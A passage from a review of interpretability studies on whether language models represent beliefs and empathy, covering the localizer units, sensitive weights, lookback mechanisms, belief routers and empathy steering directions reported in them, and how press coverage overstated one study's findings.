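When activation is measured also matters. Jamaa and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over the whole text, which dilutes any response that occurs only where a character's beliefs are relevant. The later study measured activation at the last token before the answer. It also tested each model only on datasets where the intact model did better than chance, since disabling units can do little to lower accuracy that is already at chance. It scored the probabilities of the possible answers, while the earlier study had the models generate the letter of an answer.

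Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so we can't tell which of them led to the different results. The disagreement is also smaller than it appears from the two abstracts, because the later study also found no excess damage to theory of mind for five of its eight localizers.

### One weight in a hundred thousand

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for weights instead of units. Weights stay fixed while a model runs, so it makes no sense to ask which are more active during a belief story. They measured how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on theory-of-mind stories:

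sensitivity of weight *i* = (1/*n*) Σ *gᵢ*²

Here *gᵢ* is the rate at which the error on one story changes with weight *i*, and the sum runs over all *n* stories. The researchers marked the most sensitive weights in each part of the network. Changing these weights lowered theory-of-mind scores but also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on web pages and unmarked every weight that was also among the most sensitive there. They set each weight that was still marked to the average of the other weights in the same part of the network.

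The researchers tested 14 models that use rotary position embedding (RoPE), a common way of encoding word order, on Kosinski's false-belief tasks and their true-belief controls. In Llama-3-8B, changing at most 0.003% of the weights lowered the average score from 61.7% to 49.0%, while changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. The proportion varied between models, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, because the researchers tried 25 settings for each and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores the most. Selecting the setting this way exaggerates the drop somewhat, but it can't explain why random changes had so little effect.

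The study's own scores give reason to doubt that these weights have much to do with false beliefs. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy fell by about a fifth on both the false-belief stories (from 40.9% to 32.2%) and the true-belief controls (from 62.7% to 50.0%). It fell by 8.4 points even on a control story in which nobody moves the keys and the model only has to recall where they are. In the version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions, accuracy on one kind of false-belief story rose from 87.5% to 96.0%, while accuracy on the version where the character learns the truth fell from 89.5% to 66.5%.

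The models also got worse at tasks without story characters. Wu and colleagues asked them to repeat passages of up to 100 tokens, a test they call "contextual localization", and most did considerably worse, especially on longer passages. Most also did worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only slightly in most models, but in Llama-3-8B it rose from 6.14 to 7.46.

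Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain such general damage. An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current word (the query) with one for each earlier word (the keys), and attends most to the earlier words whose keys match best. RoPE rotates pairs of these numbers by an angle that depends on the word's position, so the match between two words depends on how far apart they are. Some pairs rotate more slowly than others, and in these models the largest activations are concentrated in a few of the slow pairs. The sensitive weights tended to feed into those same pairs.

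Many heads also direct most of their attention to the first token of any text, which is called an attention sink. Changing the sensitive weights widened the angle between the query and the first token's key from 66.5° to 69.2° at the positions the researchers examined, which weakened the match. In one layer, more than 30% of the attention sinks shifted. One head began to attend to commas instead of words such as "the" and "of". A model with this problem would have trouble with any text, including one about Tom's keys.

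The term "theory-of-mind-sensitive" is accurate if it means only that changing the weights lowers scores on theory-of-mind tests. By this experiment's standard, a reader's glasses are also theory-of-mind-sensitive, because taking them away would lower the reader's score on a printed false-belief test, while taking away an equally heavy random object would not. The term names one of several abilities affected by changing the weights, and the researchers chose that one when they chose the stories used to select the weights.

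Subtracting the weights that matter for web pages doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues measured the error on the stories only at the last word, such as "drawer", which the model has to retrieve from earlier in the text. They measured the error on the web pages at every word, and many of those can be guessed from the words just before them. The remaining weights could be the ones that help a model retrieve earlier words, which would fit its trouble with repeating passages. Stories that required the same retrieval but didn't involve beliefs would have been a better comparison.

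The researchers found no such weights in Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use RoPE. Its average score rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. But Jamba's architecture also differs in other ways, and a single model can't show that RoPE is responsible.

### How "sensitive" became "dedicated"

The study appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, under the title *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. In November, the university where two of the researchers work put out a press release, Stevens Institute of Technology's *Mind Readers* (2025). Coverage followed in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs*, Digital Watch's *Language models mimic human belief reasoning* and Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*. Their descriptions of the main result differ in what they claim:

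| Source | Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Changing the weights lowers theory-of-mind scores "while also impairing contextual localization and language understanding" | The weights affect several abilities |
| Stevens Institute of Technology | Models use "a small, specialized set of internal connections to handle social reasoning" | The weights serve social reasoning in particular |
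| Petrova | The weights are "primarily dedicated to social reasoning" | Social reasoning is their main purpose |
| Digital Watch | Models use a "small, specialised internal circuit" | The weights work together as a circuit |
| Neuroscience News | "AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs" | Models have beliefs |

The word "specialized" doesn't appear in the paper's abstract, and the press release omits the damage to other abilities, which is the best evidence against specialization. The release does mention that the weights are connected with word positions. It then quotes Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, as saying that models use patterns for tracking positions "to form internal 'beliefs'". The quotation marks around "beliefs" signal that he isn't using the word literally, but the headline in Neuroscience News omits them. The abstract, reprinted at the bottom of the same page, does report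 the damage to other abilities.

Petrova describes the weights as dedicated to social reasoning, then reports the wider damage in detail a few paragraphs later without remarking on the conflict. The article also says the comparison with Jamba "confirmed" the role of RoPE.

The paper's own wording is partly to blame, along with the press office and the journalists. The paper describes its method as one that "isolates parameters specifically sensitive to ToM tasks". Business ethics was among the MMLU subjects with the largest drops, and the paper calls that subject related to theory of mind, which makes general damage look like more evidence for the label. The published title also makes a stronger claim than any result listed in the abstract.

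The over-reading matters in practice because the release also proposes more energy-efficient models that would activate only the parameters responsible for a given task. If the weights help a model track the positions of words, it needs them for every text and can't save energy by activating them only for stories about people.

### Testing for specialisation

A component may matter for false-belief questions because it deals with beliefs, or because it does something that every question about a story requires. The false-photograph control can help separate these explanations if researchers also run it after removing the component. If accuracy falls by 20 points on false-belief stories but by only 2 on control stories about outdated bus schedules, the component may be specialised, provided the two tasks were equally difficult for the intact model. A double dissociation with another component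 would rule out a difference in difficulty as the explanation.

The control should also do as much general damage as the intervention. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, changing random weights hardly affected anything, so it couldn't show how a model with mildly impaired language would do on theory-of-mind questions. The researchers could have changed more random weights until perplexity in Llama-3-8B also rose to 7.46, then compared theory-of-mind scores. They could also have changed the sensitive weights while holding attention to the first token at its original level. If the theory-of-mind scores had recovered, the loss would have come from the disrupted attention.

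Researchers can check a localizer by shuffling the labels, so that each set contains half the belief stories and half the control stories, and then selecting and removing the top 1% of units again. If removing these units harms performance as much as removing the theory-of-mind units, the contrast between belief and control stories contributed nothing to the selection. The test questions should include both true and false beliefs and differ in form from the localizer's stories.

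Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend a similar approach to studying the behaviour of language models. Researchers who study animals have spent decades designing experiments to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and they rely on many results that support the same conclusion. Much of the material needed to do this inside a network already exists. *On Emergent Social World Models* used a hundred stories about outdated schedules and similar records, but only to select units, and did not report how well the models handled the stories once those units were removed.

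## If we know how a model tracks beliefs, have we found theory of mind?

Localizers select components by what they respond to, which is little evidence of what those components compute. Other researchers have tried to reconstruct the steps a model takes from a story to an answer about someone's belief. A model would also need most of the steps found so far for stories without any minds in them, so reconstructing these steps may not amount to finding the model's theory of mind.

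### Bob, Carla and the lookback

Prakash and colleagues wrote their stories from a single template. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know. In an earlier version of the study, Prakash and colleagues reported that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, and 99% when the story also stated who could see whom. Most of their published results concern this model, which has 80 layers.

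According to their account, the model answers "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" in four steps:

1. It gives every character, object and drink an ordering identifier, which records the order of appearance. Bob is "first character" and Carla is "second character", whatever their names are.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the identifiers for Carla, the cup and the coffee together. At "beer", it stores those for Bob, the bottle and the beer.
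3. At the end of the question, it gathers copies of the identifiers for Carla and the cup. Attention heads look back for the word where the same two are stored, and retrieve the third, "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to look back again, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

The third step is the binding lookback and the fourth is the answer lookback. A model processes the story before the question, so it can't prepare an answer in advance. Storing identifiers beside each drink lets it look up whatever the question requires.

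The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the model gave an answer that was wrong for both stories. In a second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of this prompt into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the word itself had already reached that position. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer". Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so the copied activations apparently held "first drink", which is beer in the original story. If they had held "Carla's drink", the answer would have stayed "coffee".

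Two further experiments tested the earlier steps. In the first, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences about the drinks and copied the activations for "beer" and "coffee" from that version. These activations represented the same words with their identifiers reversed, and the model answered that Carla's cup contained beer. This worked best between layers 33 and 38. In the second, they reversed the identifiers of the characters and objects while holding the activations for the drinks fixed. The identifiers in the question then matched the wrong drink, and the model again answered "beer".

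If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the model then creates a visibility identifier, which links Bob's identifier to Carla's. A third lookback uses the visibility identifier to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what the model has stored for Bob. This step comes closest to theory of mind because it is the only one in which what a character sees affects what that character believes.

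The evidence is unusually detailed, but it covers a narrow range of stories. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so the account explains only its successes. More importantly, nobody in these stories has a false belief. Each container is filled only once, and a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. Without the sentences about visibility, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, the collection with the story about Noor, which does include false beliefs, but their main experiments never required the model to track a belief that differed from the facts.

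### A shared slot and a router

The experiments by Steele and colleagues did require this, because in their texts Anna believed the cup was one colour when it was another. The directions at the colour word affected answers about both her belief and reality, and Steele and colleagues call them a "value slot". They call the directions at the end of the question a "router", which determines whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes or the real one.

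The researchers needed to show that the router selects a colour rather than carrying one. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, although it is red. If the prompt ends with "The cup is", models usually continue with "red". The researchers copied the router's directions from an unrelated text, such as one where Ben believes a bowl is green. If those directions carried a colour, the model should have answered "green". It answered "blue" in every case, as if the copied directions meant "give the believed colour". Directions copied from a statement about reality had the reverse effect. The two routers were largely separate, since using one in place of the other never produced more than 28% of the effect.

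Removing the belief router's directions also showed that a model normally uses them, which patching can't show by itself. In OLMo-2-7B, removing them cut accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

A text can state a belief or leave the reader to infer it. For example, the reader has to infer what Carol believes if Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. In models without instruction training, directions fitted to stated beliefs had 74% to 97% as much control over inferred beliefs as those fitted to inferred beliefs, and the reverse was also true. So both kinds of belief seem to end up in the same slot, but they get there differently. Changing which painter Carol saw changed her inferred belief in 99% of cases, whereas adding a sentence about visibility hardly affected stated beliefs. Steele and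 colleagues think that the lookback described by Prakash and colleagues computes the inferred beliefs and writes them into the slot. They also suggest that the router may correspond to the identifiers gathered at the end of the question, but they haven't tested this.

### "Belief heads"

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system, built on Claude Opus 4.7, that reported finding "belief heads" in two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. The system used prompts about false beliefs. For example, a prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles (it was in New Jersey), then ask either where James thinks the final is or where it really is.

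In Pythia-1B, setting one head in layer 4 to zero lowered accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on reality stayed at 71%. Setting three other heads to zero lowered accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well, and setting random heads to zero changed little. This is a double dissociation with better controls than most of the studies of theory-of-mind units had.

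But the heads may have little to do with belief. The model can say what James thinks just by repeating "Los Angeles", the only city in the prompt, but it has to avoid repeating it to say where the final really is. The head in layer 4 may help to copy from the prompt, and the other three may promote stored facts over copied text. This would also explain why removing those three produced a perfect score on James's belief. A prompt about an outdated brochure that lists Los Angeles as the venue would have tested this, because it involves the same copying but nobody's belief.

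The results for other models also fit the copying explanation. In two of the three Qwen models that the system examined, the main head for James's belief is in the first layer. A head there receives only information about individual words and their positions, so it can hardly represent what anybody believes. Even the practical benefits are hard to attribute to the heads. Wang and colleagues used a probe to recognise the type of question and amplified the corresponding heads, but the largest improvement (15.3 percentage points) was in Pythia-410M, where the system had not cleanly located any belief heads.

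### What models learn first

Wang and colleagues found that after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B was already good at reporting beliefs stated in the prompt. Yet Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size they tested stayed at chance on false-belief stories throughout training. These results are compatible because the false-belief stories don't state the belief, so the model has to infer it from who was present when an object moved. The belief heads, whatever they do, are therefore not enough for a model to pass a false-belief task.

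Rivière and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 through its training. Only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved on false-belief stories, and only towards the end of the main phase. The smallest version didn't improve, despite being trained on a huge amount of text, and neither did the largest Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much. This is a reason to be careful with mechanisms found in small models, since those models may be unable to do the task.

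They then asked the 13B model factual questions about the same stories, such as where the object was at the start and at the end, who had put it there, and who had moved it. They call the ability to answer these questions situation modelling. The model generally got better at them before it got better at questions about false beliefs. We would expect this order if the model used a representation of the situation to work out what people believe, but it may have improved on the factual questions first only because they are easier.

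The model could also name the person who moved the object but not the person who had originally put it in place, because it favoured the mover in both cases. Its correct answers about the mover are therefore weak evidence that it had connected people with their actions. The mistake doesn't fit well with a mechanism that binds each character to an object and its state, which should make both questions easy. Llama-3-70B may use such a mechanism while OLMo 2 13B does so only partially, or the mechanism may depend on the very regular stories about Bob and Carla.

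### Is it only variable binding?

The deflationary argument is that the lookback is only variable binding, which means attaching a value to a name so that a program can look it up later. If the story were about two shelves, each with a labelled box, a model could give ordering identifiers to the shelves, boxes and labels and go through the same four steps. On this view, the researchers have found a kind of memory, and only their choice of stories connects it with theory of mind.

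Prakash and colleagues themselves provide some support for this argument. They call the lookback "pervasive" and describe it as fundamental to how models reason about text in general. Earlier studies also found similar identifiers in sentences such as "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", which mention no people. The units that *On Emergent Social World Models* selected with belief stories also mattered a great deal for remembering what was in a box.

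A more direct test comes from Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. A belief is one of many contexts in which a cup can have a colour other than its real one. It can also be green in a painting, in a film, yesterday, or if things were different. The researchers fitted a set of directions to control the answers for one context, then applied the same directions to others. They measured how well this worked with a transfer index:

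index = (effect on other contexts − effect of random directions) / (effect on its own context − effect of random directions)

For example, if the directions change 100% of answers in their own context and 82% in others, and random directions change 33%, the index is (0.82 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.73. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, so two of the three only just passed. Directions fitted to the past also worked for the future, which the researchers had added later as a new test. Belief didn't stand out from the other contexts. The name "belief router" therefore seems too narrow, because the directions also work for sentences like "yesterday the cup was blue", which don't involve a mind.

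However, the same three models did badly in the other study by Steele and colleagues, when asked what an observer believed after seeing only one of two painters. Two of them tended to repeat the most recent colour, and the third was unreliable. The researchers therefore found the shared router in models that can't reliably infer beliefs. They have shown that larger models use a value slot for counterfactuals and paintings much as they do for beliefs, but they measured the router's transfer index only in the small models. A more capable model might treat beliefs separately.

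Even if the mechanism is completely general, it doesn't follow that the model lacks theory of mind. A simple calculator can multiply, even though it does so by repeatedly shifting and adding numbers with the same circuit it uses for addition. Similarly, theory of mind may consist of general operations arranged to track what people believe, and explaining how those operations work doesn't show that the capacity is missing. People presumably also rely on general memory and attention to reason about beliefs, so if using general parts ruled out theory of mind, people might not have it either.

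This reply argues that a model could have theory of mind, but it doesn't show that any model does. A calculator multiplies because its steps give the right product for any numbers that fit on the display. A device that had memorised a few products would not be multiplying, however well we understood its wiring. Likewise, the arrangement of bindings and lookbacks would have to work for mental states in general to count as theory of mind. The evidence so far mostly covers one mental state in a few kinds of story.

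The two sides also disagree about less than it seems, since both can accept that the memory is general. It matters more whether anything in the model captures the particular ways in which minds work. Researchers can test, for example, whether it captures the connection between what people see and what they believe, or between what they believe and what they do.

### Matched stories without minds

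The visibility lookback is the best candidate for a step specific to minds, but nobody seems to have tested it on a story without minds. Such a story could say that folder A automatically copies the contents of folder B, but B doesn't copy A. If the same identifiers link the folders, the step is a general way of passing information along. If the model solves the folder stories just as well by other means, there is a better case for a mechanism specific to seeing and believing. The experiments with stories about paintings and about yesterday don't settle this, because the stories state each colour outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what someone saw.

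A second test would examine the actions a model predicts. In another experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Qwen2.5-3B read that blue and green objects go to Anna, while red and brown ones go to Ben. One set of directions changed the colour the model reported every time but never changed who received the object. Another set changed the recipient every time but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. In Falcon3-3B the separation was less clear. Nobody in this experiment had a false belief, but the result matters for studies of belief because directions that control what a model says Anna believes may have no effect on what it predicts she will do. Predicting behaviour is half of the usual definition of theory of mind.

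### Desires, knowledge and nested beliefs

Researchers have barely tested whether the same mechanism handles other mental states. Steele and colleagues showed that a router fitted to "believes" also works for "reckons" and "is convinced", but these all describe belief. The nine contexts in their companion paper include dreams and reported speech, but no desires. Desires would make a good test because they affect behavior differently. If Anna believes the cup is blue, she may call it blue. If she wants it to be blue and knows that it is red, she may paint it. A mechanism that only stores "blue" under Anna's name can't distinguish these cases, so a model that predicts both correctly must have something more.

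Knowledge would be another good test, because people can know only what is true. The stories about Bob and Carla can't separate knowledge from belief, since every belief in them is correct.

Steele and colleagues tested nested beliefs with texts in which Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model must say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of the questions correctly before instruction training and 94% after it. But when the researchers guided the model without instruction training through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, it answered nearly everything correctly. It had apparently failed because it couldn't combine the steps without help.

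In the instruction-trained model, directions fitted to simple beliefs had 90% as much control over nested beliefs as directions fitted to nested beliefs did, so the two kinds of belief shared a value slot. In a 14B model, nested beliefs had their own router, and the router for simple beliefs couldn't replace it. Steele and colleagues treat both results as preliminary, since each comes from one model. A flexible capacity would presumably repeat the same steps at each level, so a separate router for nested beliefs could mean that the model learned the levels one by one. The researchers also found separate routers for a painting of a photograph, which again suggests that nesting isn't specific to minds.

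Success on nested stories can also depend heavily on wording. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 88% correctly in this version, but between 57% and 65% when the story instead had someone move an object while another character was away. It got those lower scores mostly by choosing a location based on the location's position in the text.

### From stock stories to conversation

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) studied negotiations and attempts at persuasion rather than short stories. In the negotiations, two people divide food, water and firewood, and the model has to work out what each of them believes, wants and intends. The researchers wanted to know whether intervening on the layers that carry this information would also make a model better at taking part in these conversations.

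To find the layers, Li and colleagues used two copies of the same model. The first copy read the conversation. They passed its activations from a single layer to the second copy, which answered questions about the speakers. The answers were most accurate when the activations came from early layers. With Llama-3-8B, for example, accuracy on the first speaker's desires was 40.8% with activations from layer 2 and 2.4% with activations from layer 24. They concluded that models encode theory of mind mainly in their early layers.

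This conflicts with the finding by Prakash and colleagues that the lookbacks occur in the middle of the network or later, but that may be an artefact of the method. Activations in the first layers are still close to the words of the conversation, so the second copy can read the conversation from them and do the reasoning itself. It scores about as well when it reads the text directly (39.8% on the same question). The low scores for later layers may only mean that the second copy can't interpret their activations. The method therefore shows which layers the conversation can still be read from, and these aren't necessarily the layers where the model works out what the speakers want.

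The intervention in *CoSToM* is also a form of training, although the paper calls it steering. Li and colleagues added a small number of trainable weights to the early layers of the first copy and adjusted them until the second copy gave the right answers about the speakers. They then had the model write the next reply in 100 negotiations. On a scale from 0 to 1, human experts rated the theory of mind in Llama-3's replies at 0.165 before the training and 0.485 after. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rating rose from 0.140 to 0.565. Other kinds of training raised the ratings to at most 0.360 for Llama-3 and 0.280 for Qwen2.5-7B.

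Training on questions about speakers' mental states improved something the model wasn't directly trained to do, which is more than most studies in this area have shown. But the improvement was within the same kinds of conversation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully explored other social situations. They also take the result as support for the idea that social reasoning is localised within models. However, they compared their method with one that trained weights in all layers of the second copy as well as the early layers of the first, so the two methods differ in more than location. Training only the late layers would have been a better comparison. Training the early layers on questions about who mentioned firewood first would also have been better, because a model that has learned to read negotiations more carefully may write better replies without any change in how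 it represents minds.

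## What do "empathy directions" measure?

Most research on empathy in language models looks for directions in a model's activations rather than trying to reconstruct algorithms. Researchers collect texts that show empathy and texts that don't, find the direction that separates the two sets, and call it an empathy direction. What it measures depends mainly on how they chose the texts.

### Subtracting one average from another

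To make such a direction, researchers run a model on both sets of texts, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract:

*v* = mean activation for high-empathy texts − mean activation for low-empathy texts

If a layer's activations were only two numbers, averaging (0.9, 0.2) for the high-empathy texts and (0.3, 0.6) for the others, *v* would be the difference, (0.6, −0.4). Researchers can use *v* to steer the model, or as a probe to measure how far a new text's activations lie along it.

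The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. If the high-empathy texts are also longer and contain more apologies, *v* partly points towards length and apologies.

Many of the labels come from EPITOME, a scheme that Ashish Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 for rating replies to people who seek support online. It scores each reply from 0 to 2 on emotional reactions (expressing warmth, compassion or concern), interpretations (communicating an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings) and explorations (trying to find out more). For explorations, a generic question such as "What happened?" scores 1, and a specific one such as "Has your brother gone silent like this before?" scores 2. All three scores describe the content of the reply. "My sister did the same to me" can score 2 for interpretation, because the scheme counts descriptions of the replier's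 own similar experiences.

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy as the willingness to put aside an assigned task to meet someone's need, even if the task goes less well. A player who is collecting coins in a game and sees someone being harassed shows empathy by stopping to help. A player who expresses warm concern but goes on collecting coins does not show empathy by this definition, but could get the top EPITOME score for emotional reactions. Two "empathy" directions could therefore differ completely if one was made from labels based on this definition and the other from EPITOME labels.

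### Perfect scores on artificial texts

Cadile had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo write 50 pairs of texts about five game scenarios, with instructions to put human wellbeing first in one text of each pair and efficiency first in the other. Cadile used 35 pairs to make a direction in each of three models, Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B (a version of Llama without safety training), and tested each direction on the other 15 pairs.

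The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen empathic text scores higher than a randomly chosen unempathic one. Guessing gives 0.5. At their best layers, Phi-3 and Qwen reached 1.00 and Dolphin reached 0.996. With 15 texts of each kind there are 225 comparisons, so Dolphin's direction misranked one pair.

These scores show that, as expected, texts written to opposite instructions produce different activations. The test pairs used the same scenarios and instructions as the training pairs, so a direction that responded only to talk of objectives and efficiency could have scored just as well. When Cadile removed 41 words connected with empathy, such as "compassion", Phi-3's score stayed at 1.00. The direction therefore doesn't depend on those words, but it may still depend on words about tasks and optimisation in the unempathic texts.

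Cadile also tried 100 random directions. Their scores averaged 0.50, as they should, but had a standard deviation of 0.24. If the two sets of texts had not differed systematically, the standard deviation would have been about 0.11. Random directions often separated the texts fairly well, which suggests that the two sets differ in many ways.

A harder test used 12 replies that Phi-3 had written and people had rated for empathy. Scores from Phi-3's direction correlated well with the ratings (0.71), but scores from the other two models' directions hardly did (−0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin). Those two directions classified the replies as empathic or unempathic with 42% and 58% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

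Cadile explains this by saying that models store the same concept in different coordinates. That would explain why Phi-3's direction can't be used in Qwen, whose layers have a different number of activations anyway. But different coordinates wouldn't make the scores disagree if each model reads the replies and scores them along its own direction, just as thermometers in Celsius and Fahrenheit agree about which day was hotter. The disagreement would then mean that the directions respond to different properties of the replies. But 12 replies are weak evidence, because the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.44 to 0.68.

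Cadile also suspects that Phi-3's direction measures the "absence of task focus", because all 12 replies had negative scores along it. The negative scores don't show this, since they depend on where zero lies in the activations. But the suspicion is still reasonable, because the direction is the average activation for empathic texts minus the average for task-focused ones. It therefore points away from task focus as much as towards empathy, and these texts can't separate the two.

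The effects of steering varied between models. The reported success rate was 65.3% for Qwen and 61.7% for Phi-3, though the paper doesn't define success. When Cadile added the direction in the scenario with the coins, Qwen wrote that it would intervene, and when Cadile subtracted it, Qwen wrote that its priority was still the task. Dolphin had a success rate of 94.4% when Cadile added the direction, but often produced empty replies or repeated the word "move" when Cadile subtracted it.

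### A partial gain, and a scale that could not register one

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) built two directions in each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B, using replies that people had written and others had labelled with EPITOME. Resonance was based on the scores for emotional reactions and was meant to capture affective empathy, while Recognition was based on the scores for interpretations and was meant to capture cognitive empathy. Each direction used 100 replies scored 2 and 100 scored 0. The labels used for Resonance record only expressions of warmth or concern, although the name suggests a shared feeling. Jisun says that the study is about empathy expressed in text.

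To check whether the directions only reflected surface wording, Jisun used a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these lists to score how much a text resembled a high-empathy reply. Jisun then removed the part of each text's position along the direction that this score could predict. The high and low texts still differed by 0.67 to 1.10 standard deviations, down from 1.33 to 2.32, so the activations contain something that this score misses. But Jisun corrected only the detection results and used the original directions for steering.

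The steering experiments used 50 prompts, 40 from people in emotional difficulty and 10 neutral ones. A classifier trained on EPITOME labels scored the replies from 0 to 2. Adding the Resonance direction raised the affective score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Jisun compared these gains with the natural gap, the difference in affective score between a model's ordinary replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The gains were about 26%, 8% and 4% of that gap.

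The gain in Llama appeared at the layer chosen without the correction for surface wording, but not at the layer chosen with it. The gain in Qwen is better supported. It grew with the strength of the steering, none of 12 random directions of the same length produced as large a gain, and adding the Recognition direction didn't raise the affective score. GPT-4o's ratings of the same replies also rose, but a second language model's ratings did not. It is less clear that the gain reflects empathy, because the classifier and the direction came from the same kind of label and might both respond to emotional vocabulary.

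Adding the Recognition direction had no measurable effect on the cognitive score in any model. Jisun doesn't conclude that the steering failed, because the classifier might have missed an effect. In a test on 617 labelled replies, the classifier never gave the middle score. It also gave Qwen's replies the same average cognitive score whether the prompts were emotional or neutral. Jisun then wrote 16 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair began and ended with the same warm sentences, but only one named what the person was going through. The classifier scored that reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily be chance.

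Suppose there is a 50% chance that steering works, and that the instrument shows an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If it would detect a real effect 90% of the time, finding no effect lowers the chance that steering works to about 10%. If it would detect a real effect only 10% of the time, finding no effect lowers that chance only to about 49%. A null result therefore needs a sensitivity check, which tests whether the instrument can detect a difference as small as the one the intervention might produce.

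Jisun ran the same sensitivity check on people. Six volunteers compared pairs of replies that Jisun had designed to differ in warmth or in understanding. They picked the intended reply in 23 of 42 choices about warmth and 21 of 47 about understanding, no better than guessing. When they compared Qwen's replies with and without steering, they preferred the steered reply 13 times, the original 16 times and neither 19 times. Because the volunteers had failed the sensitivity check, these preferences can't show that readers notice no difference between steered and original replies.

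People's failure also makes the classifier's failure harder to interpret. If people can't tell which of two replies shows more understanding, the pairs may not differ in the way Jisun intended, and the classifier may have failed on similar pairs for the same reason.

Removing the Recognition direction had a clearer effect in one model, Gemma. When Jisun removed it from every layer, the cognitive score was 0.11, compared with 0.31 after removing random directions. This difference is about as large as the one between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral prompts, which the classifier can detect. Replies also became a third shorter, which explained most of the fall in GPT-4o's ratings but not the fall in the classifier's score. Something along this direction therefore seems to matter for Gemma's replies, even though adding more of it had no measurable effect.

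### Several axes

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, made a separate direction for each of the three EPITOME scores in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. If the scores all reflected one quantity of empathy inside the model, the directions would nearly coincide and the angles between them would be close to 0°. Converted from the cosines that the paper reports for layer 15, the angles are:

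| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions and explorations | 85° | 83° | 85° |
| Emotional reactions and interpretations | 107° | 109° | 104° |
| Explorations and interpretations | 117° | 117° | 122° |

When two directions are more than 90° apart, moving along one means moving partly backwards along the other. The side effects of steering mostly fit this pattern. Subtracting the explorations direction in Llama raised the interpretations score by 0.32. But adding it lowered the emotional reactions score by 0.23, although those two directions are nearly at right angles. Ha and colleagues suggest that the questions took the place of sympathetic sentences.

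The angles also depend on which replies the researchers used. In a further test on Llama, Ha and colleagues matched the high and low sets on the two scores that each direction wasn't meant to capture. The angles between the interpretations direction and the other two fell from about 113° and 114° to 97° and 98°. This result comes from a single run on one model, but it suggests that the directions are separate rather than opposed, and that much of the apparent opposition came from how the scores were combined in the original sets.

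Interpretations were again difficult to measure. Ha and colleagues scored the same replies with a classifier and with GPT-5-mini, which used EPITOME's scoring instructions. Mistral's ordinary replies averaged 0.24 out of 2 on the classifier and 1.75 on GPT-5-mini. Steering at double strength raised the classifier's score by 1.36 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.15, though GPT-5-mini's score had little room to rise. In one example, someone had posted about the pleasure of lying on the grass. With steering, Mistral agreed that nature is calming and thanked the writer for sharing. This reply scored 2, while the ordinary one scored 0, but it shows little obvious understanding of the writer that would justify the higher score.

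The researchers also gave the models personas. Compared with "You are a person", the prompt "You are a cynical person" lowered the score for emotional reactions by 0.39 to 0.74, while subtracting the emotional-reactions direction lowered it by only 0.22 to 0.29. Yet on average, only about 3% of the squared size of a persona's change to the activations lay within the space of the three directions. That share is not as small as it seems, because three random directions would capture less than 0.1% on average, and a persona changes many things besides empathy.

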